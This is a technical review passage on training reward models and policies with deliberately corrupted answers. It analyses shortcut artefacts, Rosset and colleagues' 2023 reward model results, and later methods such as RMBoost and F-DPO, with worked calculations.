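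### A model that reads only a mark

An artefact is a feature that separates corrupted answers from originals but is unrelated to whether they are true. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on an artefact. Suppose a stock phrase appears in 80 percent of corrupted answers and 20 percent of originals, independently within each pair. A reward model that relies only on this phrase scores the answer without it higher when just one answer has it, and picks at random otherwise.

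| Where the mark appears | Share of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted answer only | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | Correct |
| Original only | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | Wrong |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | Guess |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | Guess |

Half of the guesses will be right, so the model ranks 0.64 + 0.16 = 80 percent of the pairs correctly. It would do equally well on held-out pairs, because they come from the same corruptor and have the same mark. A developer could easily take 80 percent as evidence that the model has learned to detect falsehoods. But the same model scores 50 percent on pairs in which the mark is unrelated to truth, and 20 percent if the proportions are reversed so that correct answers tend to have the mark.

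The shortcut also slows the learning of facts. A model that uses only the mark can lower its average Bradley-Terry loss from 0.693 to 0.374. For the 64 percent of pairs that the mark ranks correctly, the gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.06, so these pairs have little further effect on training, even though the model hasn't used any of their facts. Most of the remaining gradient comes from pairs where the mark doesn't help.

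Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe the same problem for reward models in general. They divide the features of an answer into those that reflect the intended quality and spurious ones, such as length or flattery. A model that relies on the spurious features can do much worse on data where they no longer go with the better answer. Developers could penalise a known shortcut, but Ye and colleagues point out that labels for spurious features are hard to get. Spurious features are easier to identify in corruption pairs, because anyone who has the corruptor's prompt can often guess which ones it will introduce.

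### Where artefacts come from

| Artefact | How it arises | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Rewriting turns a list into prose | Prefer lists |
| Length | The corruptor drops points or adds explanations | Prefer the usual length of originals |
| Lost citations | The corruptor isn't told to keep them | Prefer answers with citations |
| Signs of rewriting | Only the wrong answer goes through a second round of writing | Penalise the rewriter's favourite phrases |
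| Internal contradiction | One claim changes and the claims that depend on it do not | Penalise inconsistency |
| Favoured error types | The corruptor makes the changes that are easiest for it | Penalise negations or certain numbers |
| Improbable wording | A substituted word does not fit its neighbours | Penalise rare word sequences |

The coffee-pod example has at least the first two. Lost citations are possible in the same dataset, because the corruption prompt doesn't mention citations.

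Internal contradiction is a special case because it is evidence of an error. If two claims in an answer contradict each other, at least one is false. But a reward model that relies on contradictions will miss errors in a consistent answer. Similarly, Di and colleagues argue that breaking the logic of a mathematical solution leaves artefacts that reward models easily detect, and that a useful wrong solution needs steps that each look reasonable.

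The corruptor's instructions can also make the label mean more than one thing. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) prompts the corruptor for a close copy of a text with "some factual inaccuracies or unsafe content". If the corruptor often chooses unsafe content, a model trained on the results can do well by recognising that, and it trains on fewer false statements.

Signs of rewriting may be the hardest artefact to see. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studies language models trained on synthetic text to believe false facts. The team trained a classifier to find the false facts from the models' internal activations. Because the classifier might detect traces of synthetic text instead, they also implanted true facts and included these in its training data. In most corruption pairs, only the false answer has been rewritten, so a reward model can likewise learn to detect rewriting instead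 of errors.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found that reward models trained to prefer true statements can also learn to favor left-leaning ones. They trained models of three sizes on each of four datasets of paired true and false statements, then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, even though the team had removed what little political content it found in the training data.

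Fulay and colleagues tested whether style caused the political lean by training a much simpler model that uses only sequences of up to three words. This model showed a similar lean on the dataset of facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote, so stylistic artefacts are a likely explanation there. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relation to those of the larger models, and the cause of the lean remains unknown. The statements in the generated dataset were paired at random, so artefacts may be stronger there than in corruption pairs. Fulay and colleagues accept that their reward models may have learned artefacts of the datasets instead of truth.

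### Why improbable does not mean false

A reward model starts as a language model, so it is already good at judging how probable a text is. Most corruptions make a text less probable. For example, web pages give water's boiling point at 2,000 metres as 93°C more often than 83°C, so a rule that penalises improbable statements prefers the correct answer, 93°C, to the corrupted one, 83°C. For facts that most writers get right, this rule is hard to distinguish from knowledge, and it may be the main way a language model holds facts.

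The rule fails on popular misconceptions. A bull charges at a matador's cape because the cape moves, not because it is red, since bulls can't see red as people do. But the false explanation is so common that a language model may assign it a higher probability. If it does, and a corruptor changes "because it moves" to "because it is red", the rule picks the wrong answer.

*TruthfulQA* (2021) calls such errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that are highly probable given a model's training text. It tests for them with 817 questions in 38 categories. A failure on the test is not necessarily an imitative falsehood, because the team developed the questions partly by trying them on one model, and unusual sentence structure might also have caused some of that model's errors.

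In the formula for a symmetric corruptor, $p$ is the probability among the originals, not on the web. If the originals are accurate and cover misconceptions, the loss pushes the model away from the popular error. But if only 5 of every 100 pairs involve a misconception, a model can use the rule to get the other 95 right and memorise the 5. Its average accuracy would then be excellent, even though it would have learned nothing about misconceptions outside its training data. The rule is also likely to fail on many of a policy's own mistakes, since a policy tends to write text to which it assigns high probability.

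A builder could tell the corruptor to replace true claims with popular misconceptions, though none of the recipes above does this. It might work, because the web contains corrections as well as myths. A large language model's pretraining data probably included both explanations of the bull, and such pairs could teach the model to give more weight to the careful source. If the data included only the myth, the model would still have to memorise the answer.

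### The limit of knowledge

A corruption pair shows which answer is wrong but gives no evidence that it is wrong. If the reward model's weights already hold the relevant fact, the model can learn to use that fact. If not, it can guess, or it can memorise that 93°C is preferred to 83°C in this pair, which helps little with a question about 3,000 metres.

Rosset and colleagues are more hopeful about small models. They argue that finding a fault in an answer is simpler than writing the answer and should need fewer parameters, especially when a search engine supplies evidence. Their smallest reward model has about 220 million parameters. The argument works for faults visible in the text, such as a contradiction or an irrelevant paragraph, but is much weaker for isolated facts. Without evidence, a model needs the same knowledge of the boiling point to reject 83°C as it would to write 93°C.

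Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how reward models score answers they lack the knowledge to judge. They measured how unfamiliar each question was to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For trivia questions, they sampled 12 answers per question from the model and counted the wrong ones. They then trained reward models to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, using two versions of the training data. In both versions, half of the answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one version and all incorrect in the other.

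On new questions, the more unfamiliar the question was, the closer the predictions came to 1 in the first version and to 0 in the second, whether or not the answer was correct. Kang and colleagues call this default a "blind guess". It is the single prediction that gives the lowest total loss across all the unfamiliar training examples:

$$P_{unf} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i),$$

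where $s_i$ is the correct label for example $i$ and $L$ is the loss.

Corruption pairs are balanced, since each contains one correct and one incorrect answer. A model that is guessing blindly would therefore give both answers the same score, which is a fairly harmless failure. But if the corrupted answers contain an artefact, the model can lower its loss on unfamiliar questions by using it. Artefacts are therefore likely to matter most for facts the model doesn't know. Kang and colleagues did not test this, because their experiment used single answers with known labels and no corruptor.

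Corruption pairs also don't teach a reward model to score an honest "I don't know" above a confident guess, because both answers in a pair make confident claims. This matters in reinforcement learning, where Kang and colleagues found that scores that are too high tend to do more harm than scores that are too low.

### Supplying the evidence

One way around the limits of a reward model's knowledge is to put the evidence in its input. If a passage gives water's boiling point at 2,000 metres as 93°C, the model only needs to compare the answer with the passage. A small model could plausibly learn this skill, which could carry over to facts it has never seen. Rosset and colleagues gave their reward model an optional input for such passages. With the passages, some versions ranked held-out answers better and others much worse.

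*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* reports a more encouraging test, in which GPT-4o and two other language models judged the factual accuracy of continuations for 200 samples of web text. They did better when the prompt included the original continuation, usually written by a person. However, a judge that has the original can do well by looking only for differences. Judging with evidence from a search engine is harder, because the evidence may state the fact in other words or not at all.

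Evidence also creates a new artefact, because an original answer that ChatGPT wrote from the passages probably repeats more of their words than the corrupted answer does. A reward model can therefore get many pairs right by counting shared words. This shortcut fails if the passage says that profits rose while costs fell and the corrupted answer says that profits fell while costs rose, because both use the same words.

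Even when the evidence is clear, a reward model's score may not depend on it enough. In the template experiment in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, the Tulu 3 reward model favoured faithful answers on subjective content, but its preference was about four times weaker on safety content. When the task contained a claim that contradicted known facts, the model gave higher scores to answers that overrode the claim. This may be the right behaviour for a reward model that judges answers against facts about the world, but it is an error for one that judges them against a document. The same error could occur with misconceptions, where a correct passage may contradict what the model has learned. Tulu 3 was not trained on corruption pairs with evidence, so such training might reduce the problem, particularly if some of the passages contradict common belief.

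Passages also take up space in the model's input. Rosset and colleagues' model could read 2,048 tokens, including the question and the answer, and a long answer with thirty claims may need more evidence than fits. Newer models can read far more, but someone still has to find a passage for each claim in every answer the reward model scores, and reinforcement learning can involve millions of answers.

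## The first reward model trained this way

Rosset and colleagues seem to have been the first to train a reward model on corrupted versions of long answers. They presented it in December 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They wanted to score human and chatbot answers on the same scale. A model trained only on forum votes couldn't do this, and gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. The team blamed differences in style, noise in the votes, and the lack of off-topic answers on the forum, so they added five other kinds of answer pair, each meant to teach one quality of a good answer.

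The main model started as Flan-T5, a small Google language model with about 220 million parameters.

### The six kinds of pair

| Kind | Better answer | Worse answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Forum answer with more upvotes | Forum answer with fewer | 905,000 |
| Relevance | Any answer to the question | Answer to a related question | 905,000 |
| Search | ChatGPT answer written with search results | ChatGPT answer written without them | 35,000 |
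| Corruption | ChatGPT answer written with or without search results | Corrupted answer | 50,000 |
| Passage | ChatGPT answer written from relevant passages | ChatGPT answer written from irrelevant ones | 44,000 |
| Combination | ChatGPT's merger of the two top-voted answers | Forum answer with fewer votes than either | 69,000 |

Five of the six kinds use questions from Stack Exchange. The passage pairs use MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search queries and web passages. Some of their answers are bare passages, with relevant ones ranked above irrelevant ones.

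In a relevance pair, the worse answer may be a good answer to a different question. The team was more likely to pick answers with more upvotes, so that the reward model could not identify the worse answer by its length, style or links. The paper describes no similar safeguard for the corruption pairs.

The team trained with the hinge loss. For two forum answers, the margin $m$ depends on their votes:

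$$m = \log_{10}\frac{\text{votes for the better answer}}{\text{votes for the worse answer}}.$$

An answer with ten times the votes of another should therefore lead by 1. ChatGPT's answers have no votes, so the team gave every pair that includes one a fixed margin of 0.25. Since $10^{0.25}$ is about 1.8, the model is trained to score an answer above a corrupted one by the same amount as above a forum answer with a little more than half its votes. The margin is the same whether the corrupted answer has one wrong date or is false throughout.

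The team trained a series of models to see what each kind of pair contributed. The first used only vote pairs, and each later model added one more kind, in the order of the table. Every model trained for 16,000 steps, just under one pass through the data, so adding new pairs meant training on fewer of the old ones.

### How people judged the corrupted answers

Before training, the team checked whether people agreed with the intended ranking of the answers in each pair. Raters hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, compared 556 pairs of each type that involved a corrupted answer. They rated their preference on a six-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, and scored each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 did the same task.

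| Answer compared with the corrupted one | People preferred it | GPT-4 preferred it | Average lead in marks (people / GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with search results | 74.5% | 93.2% | 2.4 / 4.7 |
| ChatGPT, without search results | 71.9% | 89.7% | 2.3 / 4.2 |
| Top-voted human answer | 61.0% | 87.2% | 1.4 / 4.2 |

The corrupted answers were fairly believable to people. If raters picked the original whenever they noticed something wrong with the corrupted answer, and otherwise picked at random, a 74.5 percent preference for the original means they noticed something in 49 percent of the pairs, because half of the remaining 51 percent would go to the original by chance. The same calculation gives 86 percent for GPT-4. What they noticed could have been a difference in format, such as the missing numbered list in the coffee-pod example, rather than a false statement.

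GPT-4's higher figures are ambiguous in the same way. It may have more factual knowledge than the raters, or it may be better at detecting text that ChatGPT was told to make wrong. The raters and GPT-4 had to judge answers on usefulness, relevance, evidence and thoroughness as well as truth. This matters most for the human answers, which were often less thorough or less polished than ChatGPT's.

The team's 70 percent rule removed the comparison between human and corrupted answers. The rule is sensible for most kinds of pair, where low agreement among raters suggests that the label is wrong. For corruption pairs, low agreement can also mean that the falsehoods are hard to spot. If a corruptor made errors so subtle that no rater could find them, people would choose the original about half the time and the rule would throw out the whole set, even though these pairs would be the most valuable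 because they contain errors that human labels miss.

The comparison between corrupted answers and those written without search passed by only 1.9 points, about one standard error for 556 pairs. This comparison may have had a large effect on the model.

According to the paper's appendix, the basic search pair also failed. People preferred the answer written with search results to the one written without them only 57.4 percent of the time, apparently because ChatGPT could already answer most of the questions without searching. The remaining search pairs seem to have compared answers written with search results to unpopular human answers and to answers to related questions. But the main text still describes the search pairs as answers written with and without search results, so the team may have used that comparison in some training runs.

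### The result against GPT-4

For its main test, the team collected 500 research questions with no single right answer, such as "when do cover crops reduce nitrate leaching?" It generated seven answers to each question with OpenAI's models and Vicuna, an open 13-billion-parameter model. Some of the answers drew on web searches. People then judged pairs of answers, and the reward model counted as agreeing with them if it gave a higher score to the answer most of them preferred.

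The final model, trained on all six kinds, agreed with people 66.8 percent of the time, compared with 65.4 percent for GPT-4. This is impressive for a model with 220 million parameters, especially since GPT-4 had an advantage. GPT-4 saw all the answers to a question together and wrote a critique of each before scoring them, whereas the reward model scored each answer alone.

The 1.4-point lead is too small to show that the reward model was better. The paper gives no significance test, and its percentages suggest about 2,500 comparisons, which would give each agreement figure a standard error of about one point. GPT-4 also declared a tie in 8.9 percent of cases, and the paper doesn't explain how it counted these. If ties counted as disagreements, GPT-4 agreed with people in about 72 percent of the pairs it decided.

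GPT-4 agreed with people more often than the reward model did in five of the nine pairings of answer sources. The reward model came out ahead overall because it led by 16 and 20 points in two pairings. Always choosing the source that people preferred in each pairing would have matched people's choices about 70 percent of the time, more often than either model did. That rule requires knowing the results in advance, but it means that a model could reach 66.8 percent mostly by recognising which system tends to write better answers.

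The test also has little to do with false statements. When the judges listed the flaws in each answer, they marked between 2 and 13 percent of answers as inaccurate, depending on the source and the pairing, and up to 46 percent as too broad. They may well have missed some errors, but those could not have affected their preferences. The 66.8 percent figure is therefore good evidence that the mixture of pairs worked for general quality, but weak evidence that the model could detect falsehoods.

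The model did much worse on answers from a system it had not trained on. The test used 17,622 pairs of answers from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that browses the web before it answers. Each pair had a clear human preference. The final model picked the preferred answer in 58.1 percent of pairs, compared with 56.7 percent for always picking the longer answer.

### What adding the corruption pairs did

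The table compares the model version trained just before the team added corruption pairs with the one trained just after. It also includes the next version, which added the passage pairs. The first four rows give the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly. "Shown" means the model's input included the evidence passages.

| Test | Before | With corruption pairs | With passage pairs too |
|---|---|---|---|
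| Written with search over written without, evidence shown | 69.5 | 22.8 | 73.7 |
| Same, evidence hidden | 76.4 | 71.3 | 55.1 |
| Relevant passages over irrelevant ones, evidence shown | 54.5 | 87.7 | 98.4 |
| Same, evidence hidden | 82.3 | 76.0 | 91.4 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of GPT-4's answers | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of text-davinci-003's answers | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Mean reciprocal rank measures how highly the reward model ranks a source's answers among the seven answers to each research question. First place counts as 1, second as 1/2, third as 1/3 and so on, averaged over all questions. A random order gives 0.37. When the reward model was trained with the corruption pairs, GPT-4, the strongest model in the comparison, fell below 0.37, while text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, rose above it.

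The most striking change is the drop from 69.5 to 22.8 percent. When the model saw the passages, it preferred the answer that ignored them in more than three quarters of cases. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the model had learned something that made it consistently favor the wrong answer.

Smaller declines appear almost everywhere else. Apart from the reciprocal ranks on the research questions, the paper reports 17 accuracy and ranking figures for both versions, and 16 of them got worse with the corruption pairs. Most of these changes are under one point. Accuracy on WebGPT's answers fell from 57.6 to 55.4 percent, which is lower than always choosing the longer answer would score. The only figure that improved measured how well the model, when shown the evidence, distinguished answers based on relevant passages from answers based on irrelevant ones.

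Rosset and colleagues do not explain the decline or mention it in their discussion. Their table of agreement with human judges omits the version that first added corruption pairs, though it includes the versions just before and after it, at 56.5 and 65.9 percent.

#### A possible artefact

One explanation is that the reward model learned to mark down answers that look as if they were written from search results. The corruptor made its wrong answers from such answers, so it likely kept their subject, many of their specific claims and perhaps their way of citing facts. An answer written without search has less in common with the wrong answers. The corruption pairs rank both ChatGPT answers above the corrupted one, but don't rank them against each other.

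For example, suppose the model gives 1.0 to the answer written without search, 0.7 to the answer written with it, and 0.4 to the corrupted answer. The first two both beat the corrupted answer by more than the margin of 0.25, so the loss on both training pairs is zero, even though the model scores the answer based on evidence lower than the one written without it. If the team removed the direct comparison between the two uncorrupted answers, as the appendix indicates, little in the training would have corrected this ranking. The pair that only just passed the human check, in which an answer written without search beats a corrupted one, would even have encouraged it.

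This explanation is an inference, and its simplest form doesn't fit one result. The model improved from 54.5 to 87.7 percent at preferring answers from relevant passages to answers from irrelevant ones, but it should have become worse at this if it had only penalised answers that resembled the passages. The explanation therefore also needs the model to mark down answers that disagree with the evidence. Both answers in this test were written from passages, so a penalty on that style would affect them about equally, and disagreement with the evidence would determine which one the model preferred.

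The average scores are consistent with this. When the version trained with corruption pairs was shown the evidence, its scores fell by 0.38 for answers based on relevant passages and by 0.53 for answers based on irrelevant ones. Before the corruption pairs were added, the former fell by 0.06 and the latter rose by 0.27. The corruption pairs may have taught the model both a useful skill, comparing an answer with its evidence, and a harmful habit.

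The much smaller drop when the evidence was hidden is harder to explain, because an answer's style is visible either way. Perhaps most corruption pairs in training included passages in the input, so the model could have learned to apply the penalty only when passages were present. The paper doesn't specify which training pairs came with evidence, so this is a guess.

#### Other explanations

The decline could also come from the changed mixture of data. Because the number of training steps was fixed, adding the corruption pairs may have weakened what the model learned from the search pairs. The ranking of the seven sources fits this explanation well. For six of them, the mean reciprocal rank with the corruption pairs is between the values before and after the team added the search pairs, or equals one of them. For GPT-4's answers, for instance, it rose from 0.18 to 0.47 with the search pairs,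 then fell to 0.32 with the corruption pairs.

The changed mixture may account for some of the ranking changes, but it probably does not explain the reversed preference, with the score falling to 22.8 percent. The model scored 53.9 percent on the same test when trained without search or corruption pairs, so losing everything it had learned from the search pairs should have returned it to about that level. Only about 1 in 18 of the Stack Exchange questions had a corrupted answer, so the amount of new data was also modest.

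Chance differences between training runs might also explain the 47-point drop. The paper reports one result per version and no repeated runs, and other additions also caused large changes. For example, adding relevance pairs lowered accuracy on the evidence test from 64.0 to 53.9 percent. With about 4,800 test questions, the choice of questions can't account for a 47-point drop, but an unlucky training run might. Training each version three or four times would have settled this and required little compute for such a small model.

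The passage pairs brought the accuracy with evidence back up to 73.7 percent. They reward answers that make good use of relevant evidence, which could counter a penalty on evidence-based style. Both the pairs and the questions in this test come from MS MARCO, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that kind of question. The recovery was incomplete, because when the evidence was hidden, accuracy on the same comparison fell to 55.1 percent (53.4 percent in the final version).

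No version left out the corruption pairs and kept the other five kinds, though that would have been the most informative comparison. The final model may have done well because of the corruption pairs, in spite of them, or without being much affected by them.

### What the experiment did not measure

The most direct test of corruption pairs is whether the model can rank new ones correctly. The team set aside corrupted answers to 2,000 questions for testing, but the paper doesn't report the model's accuracy on them. It gives held-out results only for the search, passage and combination pairs. Even a high score on the corruption pairs could have come from artefacts alone.

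One result in the paper suggests that the models relied on style. Rosset and colleagues also trained a version from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and from its scores for human and ChatGPT answers they concluded that even larger models can overfit to the style and length of chatbot answers. They also tried replacing the fixed margin with one based on the difference between GPT-4's scores for the two answers. This raised accuracy on WebGPT's answers from 59.9 to 61.3 percent, but the share of combined answers that the model ranked above the top-voted human answer fell from 99.0 to 59.0 percent.

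The team did not train a policy with any of its reward models, saying this was outside the paper's scope. The closest it came was a research assistant built on Vicuna, in which the reward model chose among search queries, web pages and passages before Vicuna wrote its answer. The assistant's answers scored 0.83 on average, compared with 0.81 without the reward model. This difference is tiny, and the scores seem to come from the reward model itself, which would make the comparison circular. Human judges preferred the assistant's answers to those Vicuna wrote without search in 59.5 percent of pairs. But at least one judge marked the assistant's answer as irrelevant in 39.1 percent of these pairs, compared with 16.8 percent for plain Vicuna.

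### Later work

The account corbyrosset published the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the name *axiomatic_preference_model*. Its description there is empty. In the abstract published by the conference, Rosset and colleagues said they also intended to release the training data. With the training pairs, anyone could measure how often the corrupted answers differ from the originals in length, layout or citations.

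Rosset's later papers took up other parts of the project. *Researchy Questions* (Rosset, Chung and colleagues, 2024) collects about 100,000 search-engine queries that need several perspectives and must be broken into smaller questions, much like the 500 research questions in the earlier test. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) presents a method for training policies on preferences and cites the 2023 paper.

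*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) further develops the idea of making one answer from another. It first generates an answer and decides whether the second should be better or worse. A language model then writes the second by improving or damaging the first in several respects, such as accuracy and coverage. If improvements and damage are equally common, signs of rewriting no longer reveal which answer is worse, although the two kinds of rewriting may leave different signs. In tests with four base models and three datasets, reward models trained this way predicted preferences better than those trained on other synthetic data. The tests measured overall preference, so they don't isolate the effect of planted falsehoods.

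Shen and colleagues also describe the trade-off mathematically. Choosing the label before writing the second answer reduces labelling mistakes, but the rewritten answer may be unlike anything the language model would normally write. For an original answer $y_1$, a rewritten answer $y_2$, a chosen label $l$ and an instruction $I$, the important ratio is

$$\frac{P(y_2 \mid x, y_1, l, I)}{P(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

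The numerator is the probability that the model writes $y_2$ when told to rewrite $y_1$, and the denominator is the probability that it writes $y_2$ when answering the question $x$. Training is less biased when the ratio is close to 1. A corrupted answer full of absurd claims would have a very high ratio, because a model might write it when told to spoil an answer but almost never when answering helpfully.

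*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds a control that the 2023 experiment lacked. Its method improves or worsens one quality of an answer at a time, and also creates pairs that count as ties. It makes a tie by attaching two answers to an unrelated question, so neither is useful. If a reward model has learned to reward bullet points, it will still score the one with more of them higher, and training on the tie corrects this.

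The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model for images and text, gives a more pessimistic assessment. It states that reward models trained on preference pairs with deliberate errors often generalise poorly, because they learn the patterns that distinguish edited answers from originals. This is a general form of the artefact explanation. The report cites several other studies for the claim but describes no experiment of its own to test it.

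## Later uses in training policies, judges and error locators

Rosset and colleagues left open whether corrupted answers can make a policy more truthful. Later projects tested this, mostly with DPO. Others used planted errors to train judges, or to train models that mark which words or steps of an answer are wrong.

### F-DPO

The method in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* starts from a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, released by the developers of the Skywork reward models. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as factual or hallucinated, and a language model wrote corrupted versions of factual answers. The team merged the natural and corrupted answers and sampled from them to balance the labels. Wherever the preferred answer was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual, it swapped the two. This left 45,000 pairs:

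| Better answer | Worse answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Hallucinated | 20,000 |
| Factual | Factual | 15,000 |
| Hallucinated | Hallucinated | 10,000 |

Only the pairs in the first row train the policy to prefer truth. The paper doesn't report how many of them contain a corrupted answer and how many a natural error.

#### The penalty

F-DPO changes the DPO loss for the pairs in the first row. Let $m$ be the margin by which training has moved the policy towards the better answer:

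$$m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Ordinary DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. F-DPO subtracts a penalty from the margin:

$$L_{F\text{-}DPO} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big),$$

where $\Delta h$ is 1 if the better answer is factual and the worse one hallucinated, and 0 for all other pairs. The main experiments use $\lambda = 100$. The paper gives no value for $\beta$, so the numbers below assume 0.1, the default in TRL, the training library that the team used. The gradient is the size of the loss gradient with respect to $\beta m$, which measures how hard a pair still pushes the policy.

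| Margin $m$ | DPO loss | DPO gradient | F-DPO loss | F-DPO gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 0.000006 | 0.000006 | 0.127 | 0.12 |

At a margin of 20, the policy already favours the factual answer far more than the reference model does, and ordinary DPO makes only small further updates from the pair. F-DPO continues to update at full strength until the margin gets close to 100.

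When the margin is well below 100, the loss is almost exactly the straight line $\beta(\lambda - m)$. Every factual-versus-hallucinated pair then has the same weight in the gradient, whether or not the policy already ranks it correctly. The penalty therefore mostly gives these pairs more weight. At the start of training, they supply about 62 percent of the total gradient, compared with 44 percent in ordinary DPO. Once the typical gradient on the other pairs has fallen to 0.12, the share is 87 percent.

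This would also explain why the exact size of the penalty mattered little. The team tried values from 0 to 100. A penalty of 20 already did much better than ordinary DPO, and results were similar between 50 and 100. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gradient at the start of training is 0.88 for a penalty of 20 and 0.99 for a penalty of 50, and it can't exceed 1.

A margin of 100 is hard to reach on a close corruption pair. The two answers are identical up to the first changed word, so the tokens before it cancel out of $m$. If the answers differ in ten tokens and the probabilities of the others don't change, each of the ten has to add 10 to the margin on average, which is a 22,000-fold change in relative probability. Little of this can come from the true words, because a word that starts with a probability of 0.5 can at most double in probability, which adds 0.7. The rest has to come from making the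 false words almost impossible.

F-DPO's penalty could help or hurt when a policy uses artefacts as a shortcut. Ordinary DPO nearly stops training on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly this way. F-DPO keeps training on them, which gives the policy more chance to learn their facts but also strengthens the shortcut.

#### The results

The team trained seven models and had GPT-4o-mini rate their answers to held-out questions for factuality on a scale from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5. All the rates are multiples of 0.002, so the test probably had 500 questions.

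| Model | Untrained | DPO | DPO with swapped labels | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.260 | 0.154 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | – | 0.300 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | – | 0.116 |

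Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less truthful by this measure, most clearly Qwen2-7B, whose rate rose from 0.182 to 0.238. F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on all seven and the untrained model on all but Gemma-2-2B, contrary to the abstract's claim that it improved on both for every model. Three runs of Llama-3.2-1B with different random seeds gave similar results, so the advantage over ordinary DPO isn't luck, at least for that model.

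The largest drop, from 0.424 to 0.084 on Qwen3-8B, may not reflect better factual accuracy. Before training, Qwen3-8B did far worse on this test than the older and slightly smaller Qwen2-7B, and GPT-4o-mini rated 49 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers as inadequate for helpfulness. But its hallucination rate before training was only 0.017 on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 instructions. Something specific to the held-out test, such as long answers that got cut off, may have lowered its scores, and training may have fixed that problem instead.

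F-DPO's gains nearly disappear on AlpacaEval. It lowered the hallucination rate for four models and raised it for three, and several of these changes amount to a single answer. On Qwen3-8B the rate rose from 0.017 to 0.030, or from about 14 answers to 24. Five of the seven untrained models had rates below 0.025, which left little room for improvement. Ordinary DPO again did worse than no training on six of the seven.

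GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results. A policy trained on its labels may learn which claims GPT-4o-mini accepts, including false ones, and this would raise its scores from the same model. The team found a correlation of 0.8 between the judge's scores and human ratings on a sample of answers. This is reassuring about the scores in general, but it doesn't show that people would see the same gap between F-DPO and ordinary DPO.

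The factuality score also measures more than factual accuracy. In one printed example, the user asks for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The model trained with ordinary DPO complies and gets 1 out of 10 for factuality because its answer promotes illegal acts. The F-DPO model refuses and gets 9. Refusals may therefore account for some of the measured gain, but probably not all of it, since all seven models scored higher for helpfulness on the held-out questions after F-DPO than after ordinary DPO.

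TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, offers evidence that doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini's ratings. In its MC1 version, a model passes a question if it gives the one true answer a higher probability than every false one. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.500 before training, 0.472 after ordinary DPO and 0.585 after F-DPO. MC1 measures how the model ranks answers someone else wrote, which is close to what DPO trains. For answers the model wrote itself, the team reported only their word overlap with the reference answers, which was slightly lower after F-DPO than before training.

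In the TruthfulQA table, the MC1 and MC3 scores are identical in every row, although they are different measures. A score of 0.585 would also correspond to 292.5 of the 500 questions the team says it used. The improvement may well be real, but another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the size of the reported gain.

#### The missing comparison

None of the experiments leaves out the corrupted answers, so the results don't show whether those answers helped. According to a caption, ordinary DPO used all 45,000 training pairs. If so, it made five models worse with the corrupted answers included in its data.

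The closest evidence is in the column for DPO with swapped labels, where the factual answer was labelled as better in every pair that differed in factuality, but the loss had no penalty. Two models improved a lot over their untrained versions, while the other three changed by no more than four answers in 500. The penalty accounts for most of the remaining improvement, except on Gemma-2-9B, where it made no difference. The penalty might work just as well on natural errors alone, which the team could have tested by removing the corrupted answers and retraining.

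Leaving out the 10,000 pairs in which both answers were hallucinated lowered the rate for two of five models and raised it for the other three. In a test with Qwen2.5-14B, half of the data did as well as all of it, but a quarter did worse (0.050 compared with 0.012).

### Training small models to summarise

Lakara and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes to summarise news articles, either by imitating reference summaries or with DPO on pairs of reference and corrupted summaries. Only DPO used corrupted summaries, so the difference between the two methods roughly measures what those summaries add. F-DPO lacks this comparison. The scores below are the average share of a summary's statements that the article supports, as judged by GPT-4o.

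| Model size | Untrained | Imitation | DPO with corrupted summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

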